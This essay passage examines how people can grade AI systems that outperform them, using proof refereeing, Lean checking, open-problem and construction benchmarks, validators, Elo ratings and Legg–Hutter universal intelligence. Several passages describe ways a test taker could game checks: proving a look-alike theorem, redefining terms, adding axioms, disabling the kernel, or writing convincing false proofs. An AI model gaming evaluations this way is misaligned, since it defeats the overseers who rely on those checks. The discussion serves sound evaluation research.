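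The study could easily have missed mistakes that both judges made. On problems that the researchers had set aside because a figure was missing, GPT-5 correctly replied 28 times that it did not have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them wrong.

A research proof usually has no short answer to check against a key, so experts in the field have to grade it. The organisers of First Proof did not grade the first round in February 2026, leaving participants to discuss the solutions informally. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

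For the second round, the organisers recruited 30 referees, who met at Harvard for two days in June. Four AI systems had produced 39 solutions. The organisers gave each solution a random animal name to hide which system had written it, and assigned it to two or three referees. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. For 7 of the 10 problems, at least one system got one of the two best ratings.

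The referees could recognise a good proof that was new to them. One problem asked whether a randomly disturbed heat equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern. ProofCouncil proved that it cannot. Its proof took a different route from the problem authors' own and obtained a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless.

Other solutions were harder to grade. A referee called one correct proof "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Another solution relied on a claim that was presented as known but was not in the literature. The referees spent a long time on it and thought it was probably true, but they agreed that proving it would take substantial work. The organisers rejected the solution. A third solution, presented as a complete proof about the heat equation, cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere.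 The referees caught the error, but the organisers wrote in their report that it would be subtle for anyone outside the field.

In Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, the organiser Mohammed Abouzaid named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings. His colleague Lauren Williams called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Thirty referees worked for two days, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. The conditions were favourable, because AI solutions were limited to 12 pages and each problem had a human proof of at most 8.

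The third round, in October 2026, tested five systems and again used about 30 referees. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil solved 9 of the 10 problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 7, and at least one system solved each problem. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from -1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct from 0.5 upwards. Although ProofCouncil solved nearly all the problems, a third of its solutions got negative average scores for exposition. Graders at this level can therefore still judge whether a proof is right separately from whether it is well written.

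They can do so only if they understand it. In the second round, the organisers told the referees that a "comprehensible and mathematically correct" solution deserved at least the second-best rating, however badly it was written. This rule did not protect correct solutions that the referees could not understand.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Many were open, so they had no answer key.

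*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal versions stated the same problems as the originals. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain issues (*OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, The Free Press Journal).

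Such issues appeared within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The three had no Lean proofs (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). Leech and colleagues write that repairs of this kind are normal in frontier mathematics, so the fourteen revisions don't suggest unusually poor work. The number of known errors depends mainly on how much people have read, and after one day they had read very little.

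If 42 percent of the 372 main results have formal proofs, about 215 do not. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per solution, refereeing those would take more than 300 expert-days. The real figure is probably much higher, since First Proof chose problems with short human proofs that the referees could use for comparison. Reviewing a typical proof usually takes half a year or more, according to *Scientific American*. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The panel called the release the start of a process and said people still need time to understand the work (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026)).

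*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined earlier proofs from OpenAI. One chapter had only one assessor, who found no confirmed error and judged the main theorem very likely correct. The audit states that a reviewer's conclusion "must remain within the scope actually checked". A single reading that finds no confirmed error is useful evidence, but a test that awards marks has to score the answer as right or wrong.

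### How far recognition reaches

People confirmed many of these errors once somebody pointed them out. AI systems flagged faulty FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI then reviewed and corrected them. Anyone can check that the pair (9, 2) belongs in the key. The referees at Harvard accepted a proof that the problem's authors had not thought of. Premise 4 is plausible as a claim about the answers authors can find for themselves, but these cases show that authors can recognise answers beyond those.

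Test makers can therefore treat a key as provisional. They collect the answers that differ from it, ask experts to examine them, then correct the key and rescore everyone. In the example with 10 wrong keys, the perfect taker would recover all 10 marks.

Test authors also need to decide which disagreements between the taker and the key deserve an expert's time. If 5 percent of the keys are wrong and the taker also errs on 5 percent of the items, the key and the taker are equally likely to be wrong when they disagree. If the taker errs on only 1 percent, the key is wrong in about 84 percent of disagreements. But the authors need to know how often the taker errs, which the test was supposed to measure. They can estimate this from items whose keys they are sure of, although those are mostly the easier ones.

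Showing that a key is wrong is also easier than establishing the right answer. Checking the pair (9, 2) refutes the Omni-MATH key in seconds, but to accept GPT-5's answer instead, someone must show that no further pairs exist. Ballon and colleagues used a group of AI systems to help verify that answer, which is reasonable when the helpers are at least as capable as the taker. If the taker is far more capable than every available helper, people have to follow the argument themselves or find a way to confirm it without following it.

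When the referees can do neither, the sceptic's argument applies again. They have to treat a proof they can't follow much like a bad one, so a taker whose proof is brilliant but unreadable may score no better than one who writes nonsense. A taker who understands the referees well enough could also write a false proof that convinces them. The solution that misquoted the theorem about the heat equation failed because the referees knew the theorem.

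Successful corrections are also poor evidence of how often reviewers miss errors, because an error that no reviewer can recognise never appears in an audit. Epoch AI could count the 135 problems it corrected, but not those whose errors its experts and their AI systems all missed. An experimenter could insert errors into correct proofs and count how many the referees find, but this would test the referees only on errors that a human could think of.

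## Problems whose solutions can be checked by people who could not find them

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that an author can score an item only by knowing its correct answer. A multiplication from 1903 is enough to show that this is false in general. That year the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors of a 21-digit number:

$$2^{67} - 1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

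Finding the factors reportedly took Cole the Sundays of three years. Every factor of this number is one more than a multiple of 134, but someone who knew that and tried the candidates in order would still have had to test about 1.4 million to reach the smaller factor. Confirming the result takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition, which a careful schoolchild can do in minutes without knowing how Cole found the factors or having anything near his mathematical ability.

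Test authors can use the same asymmetry. They can ask for the factors of a large number that nobody has factored, and mark any answer with certainty just by multiplying. The referees who graded AI proofs at Harvard also accepted solutions they had not found, but they had to understand them first.

Many other problems are like this, including sudokus and school timetables in which no teacher may be in two rooms at once. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these are much harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. An author therefore can't be sure that such a problem is hard, only that the known methods are slow. An ordinary computer now finds Cole's factors in a fraction of a second.

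A correct pair of factors shows that the taker succeeded, but a taker who finds none may have failed or may have faced an impossible task. Cole at least knew that factors existed, because Édouard Lucas had proved it in 1876 without finding them. People who pose open problems often lack such a guarantee. FrontierMath: Open Problems is an Epoch AI benchmark that asks for objects a program can check. Adamczewski and Bloom report an estimate that 10 to 40 percent of its problems are unsolvable.

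### Letting a computer check a proof

Most open problems in mathematics require a proof rather than an object, just as no pair of numbers would show that there are infinitely many primes. People usually check a proof by following it.

With a proof checker, people can check a proof without understanding why it works. In Lean, the proof language that OpenAI used for some of its 722 manuscripts, the test's author writes the definitions and the conjecture as code, and the taker writes the proof. Each step has to follow from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results by one of a small number of fixed rules. A program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any of them doesn't follow.

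Formal proofs can be far too long for people to read. An OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the original proof relies on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

A test taker might try to cheat by proving a different theorem that looks similar, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, assuming the conjecture as an axiom, or switching off the kernel's checks. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, is built to prevent all of these. It compares the statement and every definition it depends on with the copy held by the test's author, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again in isolation. The author still has to trust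 the kernel, Comparator and the isolation.

This list covers the tricks people have thought of, and a taker far above them would be the most likely to find another. Epoch AI assumes that Lean has bugs, but expects false proofs to be very rare and fairly easy to recognise. That seems reasonable for a bug in the logic, since the same trick could usually also prove something absurd, such as 0 = 1. A second, independently written checker also helps, because the taker would then have to find a flaw that both share.

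### Sixty-eight open problems

FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent, uses this kind of check. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, and 652 of them were still open when Bloom selected the problems for the benchmark.

Open problems are not necessarily hard. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that the difficulty of Erdős's problems varies by "several orders of magnitude". When an AI system solves one that has been open for 50 years, it is more likely that nobody had seriously tried it than that everyone who tried had failed. Bloom therefore chose 68 conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Mathematicians had worked on most of them for decades. A test-taker passes by proving or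 disproving the conjecture, so false conjectures are also fair test items.

Each of five AI systems got one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The systems had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

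One of the problems shows how far such a test can go beyond its authors. The problem, which Erdős dated to 1931, when he was 18, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller largest member. With $n$ numbers, the powers of two go up to $2^{n-1}$, and mathematicians had found sets whose largest member was about 0.22 times $2^n$. Erdős conjectured that the largest member could never be less than some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra proved him wrong by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes. Lean confirmed the proof, and Bloom then had to rework it in other terms while trying to understand it.

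The official score excludes that solution because it cost $405, which was over the limit. Epoch AI had at first metered Astra's spending at about half the real price, so the system kept working, and Adamczewski and Bloom removed the result afterwards. Astra solved two more problems in further attempts with larger budgets and other settings, bringing its count to five out of 68. These attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. A score on such a test therefore depends on how much the testers will spend as well as on the taker's ability.

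The official result ranks the systems poorly. Four of the five are tied at zero, although they presumably differ in mathematical ability, and Astra leads them by only two problems. A system with an even chance of solving each of those problems would fail both in a single run a quarter of the time. Astra was not just lucky, since it solved one of the two in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, but nobody gave the other systems as many attempts.

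A system may also have done good mathematics on problems where it scored zero. It could find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on theorems missing from the library. It would also get no credit for partial progress, or for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, which mathematicians would often regard as the final result on that conjecture.

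A solved conjecture also loses its value as a test item. Manrique, Xia and Szeider (2026) point out in *SqueezeBench* that each open problem can be solved for the first time only once. After that the solution is public, and a later system may reproduce it. Testers can leave out the problems that were solved before a system's training ended and compare systems on the rest, as Adamczewski and Bloom suggest, but most takers score zero on the remaining problems.

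### Scoring how good a solution is

Construction problems reduce the number of ties, because one valid answer can be better than another. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) assembles 69 of them from 14 families. In one, the test taker must build a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, with as many points as possible. No point may be joined to more than four others, and it must be possible to get from any point to any other along at most five lines.

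GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, submitted a graph with 203 points, each with at most 4 neighbours. A computer can quickly confirm that all 20,503 pairs of points are at most five steps apart. The largest published graph that meets these limits has 364 points, and nobody knows the maximum. It cannot exceed 485, since each of a point's 4 neighbours leads to at most 3 new points, and so on for five steps.

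Zhang turns the result into a "relative quality". With $a$ for the size of the taker's construction and $h$ for the reference,

$$r = \begin{cases} a/h & \text{if larger is better} \\ h/a & \text{if smaller is better} \\ 0 & \text{if the answer is invalid} \end{cases}$$

Astra's graph scores $203/364 \approx 0.558$. The score has no cap, so a graph with 400 points would score 1.10. The overall score is 100 times the average over the 69 problems. For 30 of them, the reference is the best published construction. For the other 39, it is the best that Zhang's algorithms produced, which may be weaker than what mathematicians have published.

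| System (high effort) | Overall score without tools | Overall score with tools | Quality on the 30 published records, with tools | Records matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.90 | 143.16 | 0.998 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.81 | 180.06 | 0.985 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.85 | 119.35 | 0.961 | 23 |

Without tools (code execution and web access), the nine models Zhang tested had overall scores ranging from 7.55 to 91.90, so the exam separates current models much better than FrontierMath Erdős does. None of the models beat a published record, with or without tools.

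With tools, however, the three systems all score just below 1, the score for matching the published record. The best human work thus acts as a new ceiling. Matching a record is only weak evidence of ability, since a system with web access might look up the construction, but beating one requires a discovery. Much higher scores may be possible. In one colouring problem, the best known solution covers the numbers up to 1,696, and the proven upper limit is 13,699. But that limit may be unattainable, and if a record is already the best possible, no person or system, however able, can score above 1.

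In the table, Opus 5.5 leads overall, but Astra leads on the published records. Zhang traces the overall lead mainly to a family of geometry problems and to one problem about strings of 64 digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The taker has to find as many strings as possible such that any three of them have three different digits in at least one position. Astra described its strings with a table of 11 rows, which generates $3^{11} = 177{,}147$ strings. This is nine times the reference, so the relative quality is 9. A twelfth row would have tripled the number of strings, raising the relative quality to 27 and Astra's overall score by 26 points.

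If Zhang had counted rows instead of strings, Astra's answer would score 11/9, or about 1.2, and a twelfth row would add little. This is the choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis that Yudkowsky's line left open. The check proves Astra's answer valid and counts its strings, but it doesn't measure how much more intelligence it takes to find nine times as many.

Limits on how much text a model can write can also reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.90 at medium effort but 43.73 at high effort, where it used up its text allowance before answering 32 of the 69 problems.

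When systems get too good at the problems, Zhang can make the problems larger. For graphs in which each point has at most three neighbours, increasing the permitted number of steps from 4 to 10 lowered the scores of all four systems tested. Astra fell to 0.30 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to zero. But larger versions are not always harder. In one problem, the goal is to find a large set of points in many dimensions with no three in a line. The largest such set in six dimensions has 112 points. In twelve dimensions, Astra combined two of these sets to get $112^2 = 12{,}544$ points, which is 97 percent of the best known result.

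Manrique and colleagues use a reference that test takers can improve. One of their problems concerns Golomb rulers, in which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. The shortest ruler with four marks has them at 0, 1, 4 and 6. Nobody has a formula for the shortest length with $n$ marks, so the benchmark keeps the best lower and upper limits that anyone has proved in Lean. For 28 marks, these are 536 and 585. A new limit replaces the old one if the test taker proves that it is correct, no worse for any $n$ and better for at least one.

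The problem can therefore still be used after a system succeeds at it. Systems based on Claude Opus 5 improved all 20 records in the benchmark, which were deliberately weak at the start, and systems based on two newer models then improved 19 of the 20 again. So far, the systems have mostly been catching up with known results. Opus 5 did not beat the published literature on any record, and one of the newer systems adapted a Lean proof it found online. Manrique and colleagues acknowledge that if no system can improve any record, the test takers are tied again.

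### Letting the machine set the questions

12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI* (February 2026) proposes testing an AI by having it write an exam for humans. The essay argues that humans write tests for children, animals and machines because they are more intelligent than all of these, so a superintelligence should be able to write one for humans. In this exam, which the essay calls "AI's First Exam", the questions must be ones that human experts with existing tools can't answer, but people must be able to verify and easily understand the answers once they see them. The AI must also have the answer key. The essay says that any system that can write such an exam "is obviously an ASI".

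A very short program with no intelligence at all could write an exam that no expert can answer but anyone with a laptop can check. It would use a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length and is quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. The program picks 60 characters at random and publishes their hash, and the test-taker has to find a text that produces it. Once the program reveals the 60 characters, anyone can hash them and instantly confirm that they match.

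A planted answer is one that the author knows only because they built the question around it. Human authors can also plant answers in tests for a superintelligence, so the fourth premise of the sceptical argument is false as worded. For example, someone who publishes the hash of a random text knows the text, but no other human could find it from the hash.

Such an item is nevertheless a very poor test of intelligence. If a 256-bit hash function has no weakness, the only method is guessing, and a match takes about $10^{77}$ guesses. A machine that made $10^{18}$ guesses per second would need $10^{59}$ seconds, while the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. The village idiot, Einstein and a superintelligence would all score zero, so their scores would not reveal who is more able.

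It would be different if the function had a flaw that a very able mind could find. A reader of the essay suggested asking the test taker to factor a number as large as those used in strong encryption, and thought it reasonable to believe that a superintelligence would succeed. Success would be impressive if it came from a new factoring method. But a large enough quantum computer could also factor the number using an algorithm from 1994, in which case the test would mostly measure the taker's hardware.

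In the essay's test of the idea on two AI systems, both used planted answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed to have thought of a 20-word sentence about AI. The initials of the words had to spell the start of a phrase associated with Alan Turing, the letters had to be worth 204 points in Scrabble, and the characters' numeric computer codes had to add up to 14,048. Many other sentences presumably fit, and only Gemini could say which it had in mind. Gemini's total is also wrong, because the sentence begins with a capital M and Gemini added the code for a lowercase one. The correct total is 14,016.

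Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words that it said followed a single rule, then could not state a rule that fit them all. It admitted that it could not be its own answer key. Anyone can find such mistakes by doing arithmetic or looking at the words, so requiring a verifiable answer at least helps expose errors.

On 23 February 2026, the author added a fourth condition: an AI that sets such an exam must also be able to pass it without looking at the key. This could be tested by giving the questions to a fresh copy of the AI that has never seen the key. The copy could not recover a random text from its hash any more than anyone else could, so an exam built on that trick would fail the condition. Another reader similarly proposed that a different AI, or a new instance of the same one, should be able to solve the test.

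The amendment is an improvement, but a different AI would be a better stand-in for a fair taker than a copy. Two copies of a system have the same habits, so if the question is which sentence the first copy chose, the second might guess it because it would have chosen the same one. A system with far more computing power than the examinees could also meet all four conditions by setting long calculations.

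Even an honest success would prove less than the essay claims. Suppose GPT-6 Astra had put Erdős's question from 1931 on its exam. Mathematicians had failed to answer it for decades, the system solved it without an answer key, and a computer can verify the proof. But the system did not solve 63 of the other conjectures on Bloom's list, and few people would call it obviously superintelligent because of one result. The exam can show that an AI is ahead of humans on particular questions, but not, by itself, how far ahead it is or whether it is ahead elsewhere.

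### Checks that catch only some mistakes

Most questions cannot be settled by multiplication or a formal proof. *UQ* contains 500 questions, selected from about three million, that had gone unanswered for at least two years on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They range from mathematics and physics to history and science fiction, where someone may want the title of a book whose plot they half remember.

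*UQ* relies on the hope that AI models are better at judging answers than at finding them. On a sample of hard exam questions, OpenAI's o3 gave the right answer about 20 percent of the time, but judged other models' answers correctly about 65 percent of the time. These figures overstate how much better o3 is at judging, since tossing a coin would get half of the judgements right.

The researchers then combined models and repeated checks into stricter validators, and tested them on 500 answers to exam questions with answer keys. The percentages reported for the most precise validator imply that 65 of these answers were right. It passed 40 answers, of which 16 were right, and rejected the other 49 right ones. It was correct in 85.4 percent of cases, but rejecting every answer would have been correct in 87 percent. It can still save human reviewers time, because 40 percent of the answers it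 passed were right, compared with 13 percent of the whole set.

A validator this weak can't be trusted to rank test takers. When the researchers had six validators of different strength rank the same models, each of four models came first under at least one validator. The strongest validator ranked them correctly, but on unsolved questions nobody would know which validator to trust, so people have to make the final decision. Of 144 answers to the unsolved questions that passed validation, people were able to check 91 and found 10 correct. Wrong answers often cited publications that don't exist, which the validator had failed to detect.

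People can also check answers for contradictions, which can expose a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a forecaster says an event has a 70 percent chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 50 percent chance of not happening. Whatever the true probability, the errors in the two estimates add up to at least 20 percentage points.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of two boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse again, which a record can't do. An AI judge granted bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

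The chess result is the most relevant to the sceptic, because the best chess engines are far stronger than any human. People who would lose every game to such an engine can still prove that some of its judgements are wrong. But contradictions are of limited use for ranking minds. A contradiction shows that at least one of two answers is wrong without showing which, and the absence of contradictions doesn't show that any answer is right. A forecaster who says 50 percent to every question would pass the test that the forecaster above failed, and so would one who is always right. Two minds would also tie if humans could detect no contradictions in either.

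### Correct answers that miss the point

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to make sure that the statement matches the intended question. One of Erdős's problems involves the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several technical meanings. An earlier AI system disproved the conjecture under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading remains open. All the proofs were valid, but whether the system had solved the problem depended on which meaning Erdős had intended.

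Of the 68 formal statements in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 come from a public collection and AI wrote the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI warned in its announcement that errors might remain and was looking for more experts to review them. A wrong statement could be trivially easy to prove, and a taker would then get credit without solving the intended problem. A wrong statement could also be impossible to prove or disprove, which is harder to notice because it looks the same as a very hard problem.

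Manrique and colleagues found a similar gap in their own rules. A program that finds the shortest Golomb ruler by trying every possibility gives the true length, which is a correct limit that nobody could improve on. It would therefore end the contest, although it contributes no mathematical idea and would take far too long to run on large cases. To prevent this, they require each new limit to produce its values up to $n = 100$ within a fixed amount of computing. A person then reads the submission in case it switches to trying every possibility at $n = 101$. The researchers noticed this loophole in advance, but a test-taker much more able than they are might find one that they would not recognise.

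### What has no quick check

Mathematics and programming are unusually favourable to test authors because answers can often be checked automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that such checks are unavailable for creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated tasks that take an AI agent many steps. AI judges can score this work, but their scores are only a proxy for what people want.

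Authors who want to test wider abilities often go back to preparing the answers themselves. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), named after artificial superintelligence, consists of 60 research projects in 11 sciences. Its scoring uses reference results that experts prepared and tested. The work took more than 31,000 hours, or over 500 per project. The benchmark is a serious test for current systems, and the best averaged 51.6 out of 100 when systems had to choose the method themselves. It would be less useful for testing a mind that did the research better than the experts who prepared the references.

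Strategy can sometimes be judged by results, but slowly. Suppose one adviser's plans succeed 60 percent of the time and another's 50 percent. An examiner would need about 200 plans from each before the difference clearly stood out from chance. Testing that many in a game takes a few hours of computing. If the plans are for companies or governments and take five years to succeed or fail, the examiner would need an improbable number of clients and would have to assume that their problems were equally difficult.

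Even in mathematics, checking proofs doesn't test everything mathematicians value. Adamczewski and Bloom write that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that people admired Erdős as much for his questions as for his theorems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. No program can certify that a question is good. Mathematicians usually judge that years later by what the question has led to, which they must be able to understand.

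## Contests and rule-generated tasks

A contest such as chess needs no list of correct answers, because the players set each other problems and a very simple program can determine who won. Test authors can also avoid writing answers by using a mathematical rule to generate the tasks and score the results.

### Ranking players by their results

Chess ratings follow a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

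$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, and lists of chess programs, or engines, put the best ones at around 3,640. The gap is about 760 points, so his expected score would be

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{760/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 79.4} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 percent. In 100 games he could expect two or three draws and 97 or 98 losses.

The ratings come from results alone. After each game, a top player's rating typically changes by 10 times the difference between the actual and the expected score. A player facing an opponent rated 760 points higher drops 0.1 points for a loss and gains about 5 for a draw.

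This is the same curve as in item response theory, with the opponent in place of the item. Unlike items, whose difficulty is fixed, opponents improve along with the test-takers. When a new engine beats all the old ones, it becomes the opponent for the next engine to beat, so nobody has to write a harder question.

Suppose a club player rated 1,500 wants to compare two chess engines rated 3,500 and 3,600. Playing against them would be useless, because the player could expect to score only about one point in 100,000 games against the weaker engine and one in 178,000 against the stronger. But if the engines play each other, the stronger one should score about 64 percent, and a hundred games would usually be enough to show it. Detecting a gap of 10 points could take about 5,000 games, which computers can play unattended. The club player only has to know which moves are legal and when a game is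 over, and a program can check both.

So the third premise of the sceptical argument, that an author must know an item's correct answer to score it, is false for contests. The club player does not know the best move in most of the positions and could not recognise it.

Yudkowsky has made the related point that you can be confident a much stronger player will beat you without knowing what moves they will make. If you could predict every move, you could play just as well yourself. You can predict the result because you know what your opponent is trying to achieve and that they are better at it. A test author therefore only has to understand the goal. But confidence that a player will win has to come from their earlier results. A club player who watches an unknown engine give up its queen can't tell whether the move is brilliant or a blunder until the game is over.

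### What a rating cannot show

Nobody doubts that the engine is stronger than Carlsen, but the 760-point gap between their ratings is much less certain than it looks. The ratings come from separate pools, because people mostly play people and engines mostly play engines. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. If engine ratings are 200 points too high relative to human ratings, Carlsen's expected score is 3.8 percent instead of 1.2. Even a new match of 100 games would not measure the gap precisely. If he scored 3 points, the estimated gap would be about 600, and if he scored none, the result would set no upper limit on the gap.

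A rating also applies to only one game. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Contests in many games could address this limitation. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* describes a 2002 proposal, the "Turing Ratio", to measure performance by pairwise comparisons over a wide range of tasks and games. Somebody would still have to choose the games and decide how much each one counts.

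Some games are also too shallow to separate able players. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, and a child can learn to play it without mistakes. That child would draw every game against a superintelligence. The superintelligence might still get a higher rating if both also played beginners, because it could pick the safe moves that most often trap them. The difference in rating would then reflect its knowledge of beginners, since the child also plays without mistakes.

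This ceiling depends on the task, whatever its author's ability. The inventor of Go would presumably have lost to a modern professional, yet the game can show that AlphaGo is stronger than professionals. Even a weak player could make Go deeper by drawing a larger board. Noughts and crosses would be no better as a test if a superintelligence had invented it.

Nobody knows how far the best chess engines are from perfect play. Most experts expect a perfectly played game to be a draw, but this is unproven. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that perfect play would require an exhaustive search of a game tree too large even for very advanced computers. Suppose a perfect player beat today's best engine in 2 games out of 100 and drew the rest. It would score 51 percent, which would put it only 7 rating points above the engine. Engine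 testers already reduce draws by starting games from positions that favour one side and letting each engine play both sides.

### Every computable environment at once

Legg and Hutter try to avoid choosing the games by including all of them. They informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this definition into a formula.

In their framework, an agent (anything that acts) takes turns with an environment. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when the environment tosses two coins, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this pattern.

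The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward, and $\mu$ is one of them.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$, so it is between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have a low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. A long random string has a high one.
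- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits about a millionth.

The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Test makers also rely on it when they expect people to continue a number series by the simplest rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula.

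Deep Blue scores very low under this definition because it plays superbly in one environment with a small weight and fails in nearly all others. A simple program that records which actions tended to bring rewards after each observation would score higher, because it would earn a little reward in almost every environment. That seems right for a measure of generality, though few people would find the simple program more impressive.

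The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted that observation well, then considers all possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. As Genewein and colleagues explain, no other agent has a higher weighted average across environments, though AIXI isn't the best agent in every one.

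No computer can run AIXI or calculate anyone's exact score. To show that a program is the shortest one for some environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these will run for longer than anyone can wait, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. A tester can put an upper limit on the environment's complexity by finding a short program, but usually can't prove that no shorter one exists.

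Legg and Hutter present their formula as a definition, not a practical test. Testers have to use a finite sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that approximations approach the true value as computing time grows without limit.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the formula depends on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs.

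Suppose that a maze takes 3 bits to describe and a market takes 10 on one machine, and the reverse on another. An agent that scores perfectly in the maze and zero in the market gets a total of 1/8 from these two environments on the first machine and about 1/1,000 on the second. An agent with the opposite abilities gets the opposite totals. Two testers using different machines would disagree about which agent is more intelligent, although both used the formula correctly.

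Legg and Hutter were not very worried about the choice of machine. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing machines alters an object's complexity by at most the length of that program. They expected this length to be small for reasonable machines. But the weight depends exponentially on complexity, so a difference of only 10 bits can change it by a factor of 1,024.

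Hutter later helped to show, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), that a badly chosen reference machine can make AIXI stick to any computable way of behaving, such as always pressing the same button. The machine gives a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent presses the button, but that gives no reward ever again once the agent does anything else. AIXI then keeps pressing the button unless it expects very little reward from doing so, because it risks losing all future reward by stopping.

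AIXI built for one machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another, and any computable behaviour can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

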